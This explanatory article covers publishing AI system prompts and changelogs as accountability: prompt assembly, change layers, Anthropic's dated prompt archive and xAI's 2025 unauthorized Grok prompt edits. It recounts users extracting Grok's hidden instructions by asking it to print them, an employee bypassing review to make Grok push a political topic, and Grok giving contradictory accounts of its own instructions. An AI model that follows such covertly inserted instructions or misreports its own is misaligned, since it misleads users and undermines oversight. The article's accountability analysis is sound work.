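# Publishing AI system prompts and behavior changelogs as a form of accountability

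## System prompts and the other parts of an AI product that can change

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok run on servers controlled by their makers, who can change them at any time after release, so the same app may run a different system from one day to the next. Some companies publish their system prompts, the standing instructions they give their chatbots, and some publish dated notes on how a product has changed. Both practices assume that outsiders can hold a company to account for a change only if they can see it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's published rules for model behavior "a transparency and accountability tool". It adds that the rules describe the model and not the entire product, which also includes memory, monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies. A published system prompt also describes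 only part of the product.

### What a system prompt is

A large language model is a program that learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and that further training has shaped into answering requests. What it learned sits in its weights, the numbers that make up the model itself. The same weights can serve a law firm and a toy shop, so a company that wants a certain manner, or certain limits, writes them down in ordinary language. That text is the system prompt: the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's messages in every conversation. An invented shop, Hollis Garden Supply, might use this one:

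> You are Fern, the assistant of Hollis Garden Supply. Today is May 4. Keep answers under 150 words. Check the stock list before saying an item is available. Do not recommend wasp killers; give the shop's advice line number instead.

A customer types "Can I plant tomatoes outside yet?" and gets a few sentences about late frosts. The model received the paragraph about Fern before the question, but the customer sees only the question and the answer.

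Real system prompts serve the same purposes at greater length. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, the text in Claude's apps supplies current information, such as the names of Anthropic's products, and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) sorted the contents of 407 system prompts from 62 companies and found that about 58 percent of the words concerned tool use and only about 5 percent concerned safety policy. Their sorting program was crude (it classified 35 of 48 test passages correctly), and most of the prompts were leaks or reconstructions that nobody can verify. Still, the gap is wide enough to support their conclusion that system prompts resemble configuration files more than statements of values.

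More than one company may have written the instructions behind a single answer. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias in system prompts, gives a simple example in which the maker of the model instructs it to be a helpful assistant, a second company that builds on the model instructs it to provide healthy recipes, and the user then asks for something to eat. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, call the result a "prompt stack" and point out that the companies in it often cannot see one another's instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for its models, labels each message by its source: "system" for text that OpenAI adds, "developer" for text from whoever built the application, and "user" for text from the person typing. Users see even less of the stack than the companies do, and may not know that the system and developer messages exist.

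When instructions conflict, OpenAI wants its models to prioritize system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. Fern should therefore not discuss wasp killers even if a customer insists. But the model learned this ranking in training and no separate mechanism enforces it, so the model can get it wrong.

### One request, from question to reply

Several steps lie between the customer's question and Fern's answer, and the companies involved can change any of them.

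Software first joins the pieces of text the model will receive, a step known as prompt assembly. It takes the stored system prompt and fills in any template variables, which are blanks for things like today's date. It also adds descriptions of the tools, which are programs the model may call on, such as a search of the stock list. Anthropic's *Define tools* shows the template the company uses for customers who reach Claude through its API, the interface through which other firms' software sends requests to a model. The template opens with a sentence announcing that tools are available, followed by formatting rules, the tool descriptions, the customer's own system prompt and some tool settings. The system prompt a developer writes is therefore only part of the system prompt the model receives.

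The software may also add relevant data retrieved from a connected database, as IBM's *RAG vs. fine-tuning vs. prompt engineering* explains. For Fern, that might be the shop's planting calendar. The prompt also includes earlier messages in the conversation and the new question. If a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model, OpenAI's software shortens it, keeping the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not notice.

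The combined prompt text can be much longer than the part a company publishes. Patsakis and colleagues compared Anthropic's published prompts for five Claude models with leaked versions. The published texts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, and tool instructions made up most of the difference.

In the next step, routing, the provider's system chooses which model or server answers the request. A provider might send easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a large one. Routing and assembly can overlap, since a provider may keep a different prompt for each model.

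If the customer has asked whether tomato seedlings are in stock, the chosen model then first outputs a request to search the stock list. The software runs the search, adds the result to the conversation, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a reply for the customer.

Many products also use classifiers, separate models that screen inputs or outputs. A classifier can stop the customer's question before the main model receives it, or block, flag or alter the reply. Microsoft's Azure cloud service, for instance, runs OpenAI's models with default content filters that OpenAI's own API does not apply, so the same model can behave differently depending on which company serves it.

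Suppose Fern starts refusing to discuss slug pellets. The cause could be a new line in the system prompt, a stricter classifier, a new routing rule, a change in the planting calendar or a new set of weights. The customer cannot tell which from the screen, and a published system prompt would explain the refusal only if the prompt had caused it.

### Three layers of change

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scores AI companies on what they disclose after release and sorts changes to an AI product into three layers.

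In the model layer, a company may change the weights by training the model further or replacing it with a smaller one trained to imitate it. It may also quantize the model, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model takes less memory and costs less to run. If the firm that hosts Fern's model quantized it to save money, the model could keep its name but lose some accuracy.

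The system layer includes most of the parts described in the previous steps: system prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tool access and routing. Abraham and Bucknall also include the amount of computation that a provider allows for each answer. The new line about slug pellets and the stricter classifier would both be system-layer changes.

Surface-layer changes affect the interface through which a person uses the model. Anthropic's updates to the system prompt in Claude's apps do not apply to its API, so a researcher who tests Claude through the API is testing it without the instructions that app users get, and a finding from one may not hold for the other. Abraham and Bucknall also count swapping one model for another mid-conversation as a surface change, though providers would usually do this through routing, so the boundary with the system layer is unclear.

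Their main complaint is that outsiders cannot verify that the model in a company's published safety tests is the one it now serves to users. They also note that rules for AI focus mostly on the model layer, while many changes happen in the system layer. A safety test may remain accurate about the weights but not describe what users now have.

### Why a prompt edit is quick and cheap

A company has to train a model to change its weights. Even fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on selected examples, can take hours or days and needs high-end processors with a lot of memory, according to Anthropic's guide for developers. It also needs suitable examples and risks damaging the model's existing knowledge. Changing a prompt takes little more work than typing, and the effect shows almost immediately. The guide is advice on when to choose prompting, so it emphasizes the advantages, but prompting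 does take less effort than fine-tuning.

The difference matters because of how software companies normally control changes. They keep their code in a repository, which stores files along with their history. Each recorded change is called a commit. Before a commit reaches the public, it usually goes through code review, in which someone other than the author reads the change and approves it or sends it back. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes the process at Meta. An engineer submits a change with an explanation and a test plan. Reviewers comment, and the engineer revises the change until they accept it or the engineer abandons it. Automated tests also run, and the company typically releases the change in stages so that a fault can show up before the change reaches everyone.

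A company can require a prompt to go through all of this without any technical obstacle. But a prompt can also sit in a settings file or database from which the live product loads it, and an employee with the right access can then rewrite it without building or releasing any software. Neumann and colleagues observe that people can write and deploy such instructions without specialist skills or changes to infrastructure, and that companies often use them for hasty fixes. This ease also means that one person can introduce a fault within minutes. For accountability purposes, an unreviewed edit is a change to a live product made without the approval from a second person that company rules require.

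Prompt changes tend to be poorly documented, even when the prompts are kept in a repository. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects and found that commit messages documented only 21.9 percent of them. Some messages were as vague as "Tweak prompts". The study covers changes up to August 2024 in applications built on language models, not the companies that run the big chatbots, whose internal records are private. It isn't clear that documentation has improved since then. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), which grew out of a workshop on the subject, still calls engineering practice around prompts immature and argues for making prompts as traceable as other parts of software.

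Two further kinds of record are meant for readers outside the engineering team. A changelog is a dated public list of changes to a product, and its entries can appear on the day of each change. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, for example, list changes to the API and related developer tools, while separate notes cover the Claude apps. After something has gone wrong, a company may also decide to publish a postmortem, a written account of what caused the incident and what the company will change as a result.

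### Four parts of accountability

Suppose an employee of Hollis adds a line to Fern's prompt telling it to recommend the shop's own fertilizer before any other brand. Holding the shop to account for that line requires four separate things: knowing that something changed, knowing who changed it and why, being able to check it, and consequences.

Customers could learn of the change from a dated changelog entry or from a public repository in which the new line appears as a commit. Without either, they can only suspect that one brand keeps coming first. Abraham and Bucknall call a change a silent update if it materially affects the behavior of a deployed system and the provider does not publicly disclose it. A classifier change can qualify even when the weights stay the same. Under their scoring, the disclosure must tie the change to a named version and a date, so "we have improved Fern" would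 not count.

The public could read the new line and still not know who was responsible for it or why it was added. The owner might have ordered it, a fertilizer company might have paid for it, or a junior employee might have acted alone, and each case calls for a different remedy. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) proposes that public bodies keep numbered versions of their prompts and record the reason for every accepted change. A company could do the same without naming individual staff, by stating which team made each edit and whether anyone approved it.

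Outsiders checking a published prompt need to establish that it is the text in use and that it has the effect it appears to have. Posting the text on a website doesn't prove that it is in use. The public-sector proposal would address this with logs that link each output to the exact version of the prompt behind it, though outsiders would need access to the logs. Evidence on the effect of prompts is contradictory, according to a review of 287 papers on system-level instructions by Neumann and colleagues. Some studies report that such instructions reduce unsafe answers, while others report that models lose track of instructions in long conversations or follow a lower-ranking instruction more reliably than a higher one. A published prompt is therefore decent evidence of what a company intended but weak evidence of what its product does. Neumann and colleagues warn of a "compliance illusion",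 in which a well-worded prompt satisfies a disclosure rule while nobody examines the product's behavior.

Publishing a prompt may give evidence to those with the power to impose consequences, but they don't have to use it. Customers can leave, a regulator or a court can act where the law gives it grounds, and the shop can take away an employee's access to the prompt. Imposing consequences is harder when several companies control different parts of the prompt stack. If Hollis rents Fern's model from a supplier, a customer with a complaint first has to find out whether the advice came from the shop's line about fertilizer or from something in the supplier's system.

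## Anthropic's published system prompts since 2024

On August 26, 2024, Anthropic published on its documentation site the default system prompts for Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each dated July 12, 2024. Alex Albert, the company's head of developer relations, announced the page on X, writing that Anthropic would "log changes we make to the default system prompts" on the Claude website and in the mobile apps. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior*, no AI provider had done this before. Other companies' prompts had often become public because someone had coaxed a chatbot into repeating them, which VentureBeat described as a hobby among people who try to break chatbots' rules. VentureBeat also noted that Claude's source code, training data and weights stayed private.

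When Anthropic opened its archive of system prompts, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) recalled in *Anthropic Release Notes* that Amanda Askell, a researcher at the company, had publicly explained Claude's prompt in some detail in March 2024.

Anthropic launched the archive while facing complaints about Claude, though not as the remedy for an incident. xAI's public repository for Grok, by contrast, followed an unauthorized edit in May 2025. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced on the day of the launch, Anthropic acknowledged that some users found Claude less helpful than usual and that people wanted to know when changes happened. It wrote that its first investigation had found no widespread problem and that it had changed neither the 3.5 Sonnet model nor the software pipeline that runs it. The new log covered only prompts, so users who suspected a silent update to the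 model or pipeline could not use it to check Anthropic's denial.

### How the archive works now

Anthropic kept all the prompts on a single page until some time in 2026. On September 2 of that year, Willison noticed that the company had replaced it with an index and a separate page for each model (*Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, 2026). Each page lists its model's prompts by date, newest first. The prompts apply to the Claude website and the desktop and mobile apps, but not to the API. Anthropic publishes the pages in several languages but leaves the prompts in English.

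Anthropic now publishes many of these pages because it offers several lines of Claude models at once. Haiku models are fast and meant for quick questions, Opus models are for complex work, and Fable, introduced in June 2026, sits above Opus. The prompts have also grown. *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*, by Copes, gives rough counts of 114 words for Haiku 3's prompt of July 2024 and 3,227 for Opus 5's prompt of July 2026. The growth was uneven. Opus 4's prompt had 1,706 words in May 2025, and Opus 4.7's had 3,678 in April 2026, more than those of its successors.

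Anthropic continues to add entries for older models. Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, and Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) has an entry for it dated November 9, 2026. Such entries are useful because a model's name stays the same when its instructions change. On November 19, 2025, for example, Anthropic told Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 that they need not apologize to people who are unnecessarily rude. Willison (2025) quoted the same rule from the prompt for the newer Opus 4.5.

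The company's ordinary changelog would not have revealed a change like that. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for the Claude apps list launches and features. The September 1, 2026, entry announces Fable 5.1 and describes it as among the world's most advanced models for coding and knowledge work. It does not mention that the model's prompt, published under the same date, contains a long new rule against reproducing song lyrics.

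Readers mostly have to find the changes themselves. According to the old single page, bold type marked updates between versions, but according to the current Haiku 4.5 page, only the January 18, 2026, version marks its changes this way. In April 2026, Willison built a tool for finding changes with Git, the program most software teams use for their repositories, which can display the differences between any two versions. *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* (Willison, 2026) describes how he had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, split the archive into separate files for each model and model family and record every prompt as a commit. The commit dates are artificial, set to match the dates Anthropic gave. In September he replaced this tool with a better version that checks the archive daily and has GPT-5.6 Luna write a short summary of each change. He chose that model partly because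 it is cheap, but mainly because he did not trust Claude to summarize its own instructions.

Willison first used the timeline in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026), which found a much longer section on child safety, a new rule on disordered eating, and permission for Claude to decline when someone demands a one-word answer on a contested subject. Anthropic had also removed an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Willison presumed that the new model no longer overused them, but by July 2026 the instruction was back, in the prompt for Opus 5. The overuse had either returned or never fully stopped, so the April comparison alone would have misled a reader.

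### Two versions of one prompt, ten days apart

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of the Opus 5 page, has entries for July 24, October 30 and November 9, 2026. The last two are almost identical. Some of the differences between them are routine, such as replacing Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in the list of current models, but two are more interesting.

The larger change concerns elections. The July prompt, which also appears on Anthropic's French page, *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), had general rules on political even-handedness but nothing specific about candidates. By October 30, four days before the US midterm elections, Anthropic had added detailed rules. Claude was to treat politicians of every party with the same effort and tone, and to describe candidates without volunteering arguments for or against them. When people asked about voting,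 it was not to point them to the candidate or party associated with their personal characteristics.

The November 9 version adds a paragraph on helping people decide how to vote. Claude should now help as fully as it can, organize information about each race around the person's stated priorities, and leave the final choice to them. It may name a candidate who fits those priorities but may not name a party or fill out a ballot.

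Readers can see that Claude's instructions for answering questions about voting changed between two known dates. The new text is specific enough to test, since anyone can ask Claude which party suits them and see whether it names one. The timing is puzzling because the new paragraph is dated six days after the election for which it would have been most useful, and the entry doesn't include an explanation. Anthropic may have written the paragraph in response to how Claude handled voters' questions in the preceding weeks, or it may have had the text ready earlier and published it along with the updated model list.

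The other change is only a few words long. Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos, which Anthropic supplies to approved organizations, but Fable has additional safety measures. Opus 5's October prompt lists these as covering biology, cybersecurity and "LLM R&D" (research and development on large language models). The November prompt lists only biology and cybersecurity. The Haiku 4.5 entry of the same date has the same shorter list, so the omission is unlikely to be a slip on one page. Anthropic may have removed or altered a safeguard when it released Fable 5.2, or it may just have shortened a product description. Comparing the versions of Opus 5's prompt can't settle which, because the safeguards are separate from that prompt, but it does let readers know what to ask about.

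Prompts with the same date can also differ between models. The November 9 prompts for Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 both contain rules about doses of children's medicine, and both direct Claude to the product's label instead of its memory. But only the Opus 5 rule exempts healthcare professionals who ask in the course of their work, so a nurse who asked both models the same question could get different answers even if both were working correctly.

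### What the archive leaves out

Anthropic now acknowledges a large gap in what it publishes. It says on its index page that, for current models, it publishes one version of the core system prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions it uses in chats with web search on and in some other chats. An earlier wording of the index did not say this, and a reader could easily have assumed that the published text was the prompt behind every chat. The versions probably overlap, since the published Opus 5 prompt includes instructions for what to do when web search is available, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

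Tool descriptions are also missing from the published prompts. In April 2026 Willison asked Claude to list its tools with their exact descriptions, and it listed 23, including tools for searching the web, fetching the weather, displaying recipes and running commands. None of those descriptions appears in the November 9 entry for Opus 5, which only names some features that a user can switch on or off. A model can make errors when describing its own instructions, so Claude's list is weaker evidence than a published one would be.

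The text missing from Anthropic's published prompts can matter to users. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Drew Breunig (2026) compared copies of the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 prompts that included instructions for search and memory. The old search instructions gave specific numbers, such as one tool call for a single fact and five to ten for deeper research, while the new ones tell Claude to make as many calls as it needs and no more. Anthropic also changed which financial details Claude treats as sensitive and which it may store in its memory. The new prompt treats salary and savings balances as sensitive but lets Claude store rent payments and savings goals. Someone who read only Anthropic's archive would not know about this decision, which affects people's privacy. However, Breunig used a collection of leaked prompts, so his evidence depends on the accuracy of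 those copies.

Anthropic can also insert text in the middle of a conversation. Recent prompts tell Claude that it may receive reminders or warnings "when a classifier fires or another condition is met", and name six of them:

- image_reminder
- cyber_warning
- system_warning
- ethics_reminder
- ip_reminder
- long_conversation_reminder

The same six reminder names appear in all three Opus 5 entries and in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the German page for that model. None of these prompts includes the wording of any reminder. They explain that the last one helps Claude keep to its instructions in long conversations, and that Anthropic attaches it to the end of the user's message. Readers have to guess the purpose of the other five from their names. The prompts also state that Anthropic will never send a reminder that loosens Claude's restrictions. This may well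 be true, but readers cannot check it without seeing the reminders.

The archive covers only the Claude chat apps. In September 2026, Willison regretted that it had no prompts for Claude Code or for Claude Cowork, which does office tasks on a user's computer. The omission matters because the Claude Code prompt contains its own security and safety instructions, according to Anthropic's *Modifying system prompts*. Anthropic later cut that prompt by 80 percent to suit the Fable generation of models. The public learned of the cut because an employee, Tariq Shihipar, talked about it, as The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reported. Readers can't use the archive to compare the two versions because it contains neither.

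Anthropic gives no reasons for changes to the prompts it publishes. Some prompts do explain a rule. Fable 5.1's prompt, for instance, has Claude avoid formatting in friendly chats because formatting makes them feel more formal. That explanation helps the model apply the rule, but the public still does not know what led Anthropic to add it. Outsiders have to guess. Willison noticed that the rule against song lyrics appeared within days of news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic over its use of lyrics in training. He doubted that this was a coincidence, which is a good guess but rests only on the timing.

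Anthropic sometimes explains a prompt change outside the archive. In its report on testing Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it disclosed that the models had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the prompt in the Claude apps had "largely dealt with" this and some weaknesses in child safety. Someone reading only the archive would see the new sentences on self-harm but would not know that they were added to fix a problem. The fix also didn't apply to companies using the same models through the API, unless they wrote something similar into their own prompts.

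The entries also don't name an author, a reviewer or a responsible team. Git normally records who made each commit, but every commit in Willison's timeline comes from his own script, so the timeline can show when a sentence appeared but not who added it. If an Anthropic employee changed a prompt without approval, the new text might look like any other update in the archive, or might not appear there at all.

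### Arguments for and against publishing

The usual argument for publishing system prompts is that people understand a product better when they can read its instructions. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, called the prompts a kind of unofficial manual and compared them to warning signs, each of which suggests that somebody once did something foolish. The 2024 prompts, for instance, instructed Claude to respond as if it were completely face blind. If Claude would not identify a person in a photograph, the user could learn from this instruction that Anthropic had chosen the behavior, whatever the model was technically able to do.

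In ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models*, Peter van der Putten, who directs the AI lab at the software company Pegasystems, welcomed publication but warned that readers may overestimate the prompt's effect. Still, the prompt does affect the model's behavior. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 on harmful requests, the model handled them better in the Claude app, with the safety instructions in its prompt, than through the API with no system prompt.

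Publication also enables outside criticism. Fable 5's prompt told Claude not to foster over-reliance on itself and never to ask a person to keep talking to it. Anthropic deleted that passage from Fable 5.1's prompt, and Breunig asked why. He thought the rule had at best made Claude end conversations abruptly and at worst been driving users away. He was speculating, and the Fable 5.1 prompt still tells Claude not to ask people to stay once they are ready to leave, but he could ask a precise question about a dated change. Although he worked from a leaked copy, the automated summary in Willison's repository shows the same deletion in the text Anthropic published. Critics therefore did not have to depend on the leak, though the archive does not oblige Anthropic to answer them.

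The main argument against publishing is that it makes chatbots easier to manipulate. SiliconANGLE gave this as a good reason for the industry's secrecy, since malicious users who know the rules can look for ways around them. Security researchers who spoke to ITPro thought the added risk was small. Vincenzo Ciancaglini of Trend Micro accepted that a prompt might help with some attacks, but pointed out that many others do not depend on it and that attackers often begin by trying to make the model ignore its prompt. Shaked Reiner of CyberArk Labs argued that secrecy mainly keeps prompts from ordinary users because attackers will get them anyway, and later leaks support his argument.

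Anthropic seems to take seriously, in some areas, the worry that disclosure helps people evade safeguards. When Claude declines a request on child-safety grounds, the Fable 5.1 prompt tells it to state the principle but not which cues it noticed or where the line sits, because "narrating the boundary teaches how to reframe around it". Yet Anthropic published that instruction along with several paragraphs on where the line sits, so it evidently considers the general rules safe to print. It might withhold the text of the reminders for the same reason, since their wording could show an attacker what a classifier looks for, although Anthropic has not given that reason in the prompts. It could still describe the purpose of each reminder without printing it.

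Companies may also fear that rivals will copy them. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* (2024) reported that people often saw system prompts as the "secret sauce" of chatbots and companies guarded them closely. Leaks weaken this argument too, since competitors can read the leaked copies. More fundamentally, a prompt written for one model may work badly with another. Shihipar said that Anthropic's newest models worked better with a shorter prompt, and that examples tended to constrain them. Breunig describes a user whose detailed instructions for making slides gave terrible results with Fable until he deleted much of them. If instructions for one Claude model do not transfer well to the next, a rival with a different model has less to gain from them. Publication can even be a commercial advantage. Alastair Paterson, head of the data protection firm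 Harmonic Security, told ITPro that Anthropic was probably trying to distinguish itself from OpenAI and Google by appearing more open.

Partial publication can lead careful readers to false conclusions. Fable 5's published prompt allowed Claude to end a conversation with an abusive user after a single warning. Fable 5.1's prompt omitted that passage, and according to the summary in Willison's repository, Anthropic had replaced the procedure with advice on staying steady in the face of rudeness. This suggested that Claude could no longer end conversations, but when Willison asked, Claude described a detailed procedure for doing so, with several attempts to redirect the conversation and then a clear warning. It said these rules came from a separate block of instructions that Anthropic adds after the core prompt and does not publish. Claude's word is not proof, but if it was right, Anthropic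 had moved the rules on ending conversations to an unpublished part of the prompt rather than deleting them.

That is a reason to publish more, or at least to label what is missing. Anthropic could list the unpublished blocks by name and note when a rule moves into one of them, without revealing the text of any block it considers sensitive.

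## The unauthorized edit to Grok in May 2025 and xAI's promise to publish

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after the second of two edits that it said it had not authorized. Both edits were political. In both cases users of X, the social network where Grok answers questions in public, noticed something wrong before xAI disclosed anything.

### February 2025: an instruction that users found by asking

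xAI released its Grok 3 model in mid-February 2025. Elon Musk, who founded the company, promoted the chatbot as "maximally truth-seeking", but some of its answers were hostile to him. As Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, recounted, Grok told some users that Musk "spreads lies", and screenshots showed it answering that both Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's co-founder and head of engineering, called the death-penalty answers a terrible failure and said the company had patched the problem.

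On February 23, an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted an instruction from Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to eWeek, a user found the instruction by asking Grok who the biggest spreader of disinformation on X was and telling it to print all the instructions it followed in finding sources. In a post that the Latin Times reproduced, Walls explained that the line came from the part of the prompt that returns search results. After the edit, someone who asked about disinformation would get an answer based on filtered sources, with nothing on the screen to show the filtering.

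Babuschkin confirmed the edit the same day, The Decoder (2025) reported. He wrote that an employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", believing it would help, and that xAI had reversed it once users pointed it out. He added that Musk had not been involved, and that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. He argued that "the system is working as it should" because xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what the company was asking Grok to do.

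He had a point, since users had obtained the exact wording and the company had confirmed it. But they got it only because somebody asked the right question after the edit was live, and nothing in Babuschkin's account would have stopped the edit earlier. This openness also depended on Grok repeating its prompt accurately and on xAI continuing to let it. In July 2025 Willison noted that Babuschkin's post about not protecting the prompts was no longer online.

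Reversing the edit may not have restored Grok's earlier behavior. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) described tests in April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI had said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspected that the company was using other controls, such as further training. The tests can't establish that, because answers based on web searches can change with the search results. When someone asked xAI to be open about such controls too, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

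### May 14 and 15: from the edit to the statement

xAI dated the second edit to about 3:15 AM Pacific time on Wednesday, May 14, 2025. It affected the bot that replies on X when a user tags @grok.

That day the bot began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers. One user had asked about a picture of a dog. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that others had asked about a wrestling match or how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. When users complained that an answer was off-topic, Grok would apologize and then bring up South Africa again. Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the *New York Times*, was the first to document the pattern, and journalists at CNBC and Gizmodo independently confirmed it.

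The subject was already in the news because the Trump administration had just admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees. Musk, who is from South Africa, had often promoted similar claims about violence against white people there.

It isn't clear when the replies stopped. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) put their duration at "a few hours", but a copy of the outlet's reporting in the AI Incident Database describes them as lasting all afternoon. Even if that means afternoon on the US East Coast, some of the replies came at least six hours after the edit. xAI later gave the time of the edit to the minute, but gave no time for its reversal. Someone also deleted many of the replies, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, which made it harder for outsiders to reconstruct the day from the posts.

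Before xAI confirmed anything, observers suspected an edit to Grok's system prompt. Two computer scientists told 404 Media that someone would edit the prompt to change a bot's output very quickly, without regard for the effect on everything else. Platformer contrasted this with a more laborious method that Anthropic demonstrated in 2024, when researchers made Claude repeatedly bring up the Golden Gate Bridge by finding and amplifying the parts of the model that represented it.

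xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day and then posted a statement late on Thursday, May 15. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) carries a time equivalent to 9:50 PM Pacific, so the statement appeared within about 43 hours of the edit. In it, xAI attributed the replies to "an unauthorized modification" that directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. The company wrote that this violated its internal policies and core values, that it had investigated thoroughly, and that somebody had circumvented its existing code review process for prompt changes. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, pointed out that this was the second time the company had publicly acknowledged such a change.

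Babuschkin had said that the employee behind the earlier incident didn't ask anyone. xAI did not explain whether the review process it cited in May already existed in February and failed both times, or whether it introduced the process between the two incidents.

### What xAI left out

xAI did not name the person who made the May edit. Its statement did not even say outright that an employee was responsible, although its promise to prevent employees from making unreviewed edits strongly implied it. The phrase "rogue employee" appeared in a joking reply that Grok itself posted, which VentureBeat quoted. The company also gave no motive, and VentureBeat could not tell whether the edit was a political stunt, a disgruntled employee's protest or an experiment that went wrong. Some readers suspected Musk because of his own posts on the subject, but that is not evidence that he was involved. In February,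 by contrast, xAI had at least described the employee's background and supposed motive, and had explicitly denied that Musk played a part.

xAI also did not explain how someone had bypassed the review. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* observed that the company had not said how an unauthorized person could have such extensive access to the prompt, or why the edit at first went unnoticed. That information matters more for prevention than the person's name does. The weakness exposed would differ depending on whether an employee had approved their own change, persuaded a colleague to approve it without reading it, or edited the live product directly. Engadget noted that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved, so the public could not tell whether there had been any consequences.

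The most obvious omission was the text of the edit. The available versions all came from Grok, which gave contradictory accounts of itself. *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reported that Grok told some users xAI had instructed it to accept the narrative of white genocide. When CNBC asked whether it was programmed to promote the idea, it answered that it wasn't. It also gave the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the instruction. *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* quoted part of this text, "ensure this perspective is reflected in your responses, even if the query is unrelated", but warned that Grok was not a reliable source.

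That wording fits the behavior very well and may be genuine. But Grok produced it after the behavior was already public, and a language model can write a plausible instruction to match what people are asking about. xAI confirmed only that the May edit concerned a political topic, whereas in February Babuschkin had confirmed the key line of a prompt that users obtained in the same way.

Publishing the text of the edit might have settled a related dispute. On May 15, Grok questioned the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, on the grounds that "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". According to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, xAI blamed the earlier edit. The Decoder, however, wrote on May 19 that the company had not clarified whether the two were connected. It considered a connection possible because the instructions Grok had recited reportedly included general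 skepticism toward mainstream narratives. But the off-topic replies had stopped the day before Grok gave the Holocaust answer, which casts some doubt on this explanation. With the text of the edit and the time of its reversal, outsiders could have checked whether the instruction was still in effect when Grok gave the answer, and whether it produced similar answers in their own tests.

It is also unclear which part of the prompt the person edited. In *Prompt Deployment Goes Wrong*, a postmortem written without access to xAI's records, Lee (2025) relayed a suggestion by the X user Colin Fraser that the instruction was in a "Post Analysis", a block of text that xAI's software inserted into the conversation. If so, the main system prompt might not have changed. Fraser was speculating, but the February instruction had also been in a specialized part of the prompt, the one for search results. If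 xAI published only the main system prompt, it could leave out the parts where at least one of these edits, and perhaps both, were made.

### Which remedies could stop an edit

xAI announced three remedies in its statement. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website that hosts software repositories, and invite feedback on every change. It would add "checks and measures" to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review. And it would set up a monitoring team, on duty around the clock, for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

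Of these measures, only the added checks could stop an unreviewed edit before it reached users. xAI did not describe them, so outsiders could not judge whether they would work. The company had already required review and someone had got around it, so another written rule would have the same weakness. A stronger check would be software that blocks any prompt from going live without a second person's recorded approval. The company would also need to control emergency access, since engineers sometimes have to fix a fault when nobody is available to review the repair.

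Lee recommended further precautions that software teams already use for other changes. A company can number each version of a prompt and test it before release. In a shadow release, it runs the new version on real requests without showing users the answers. In a canary release, it gives the new version to a small share of users first. Either kind of release would probably have exposed an instruction that made Grok bring up South Africa when asked about baseball. But somebody who can skip code review may be able to skip these steps too, so the steps help only if the software enforces them.

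The monitoring team could only discover an edit after it went live, though it could then limit the damage. xAI described the team as a way to respond faster "if all other measures fail". It would have been useful on May 14, when the edit came in the middle of the California night and its effects were plain to anyone reading the bot's public replies. It would probably have been less useful in February, when the edit caused Grok to leave things out. A monitor who read a single answer that did not mention Musk would have had little reason to suspect an instruction. Platformer similarly argued that the May edit's irrelevance all but guaranteed a scandal and that later interventions might be subtler.

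xAI said that the public would be able to "review" its prompts, but unlike the kind of review that had failed, this kind cannot block an edit. People see a change only after xAI has published it, and their comments do not bind the company. Publication can reveal an unreviewed edit, or discourage an employee from making one, only if the edit would appear in the public files.

### The repository as first published

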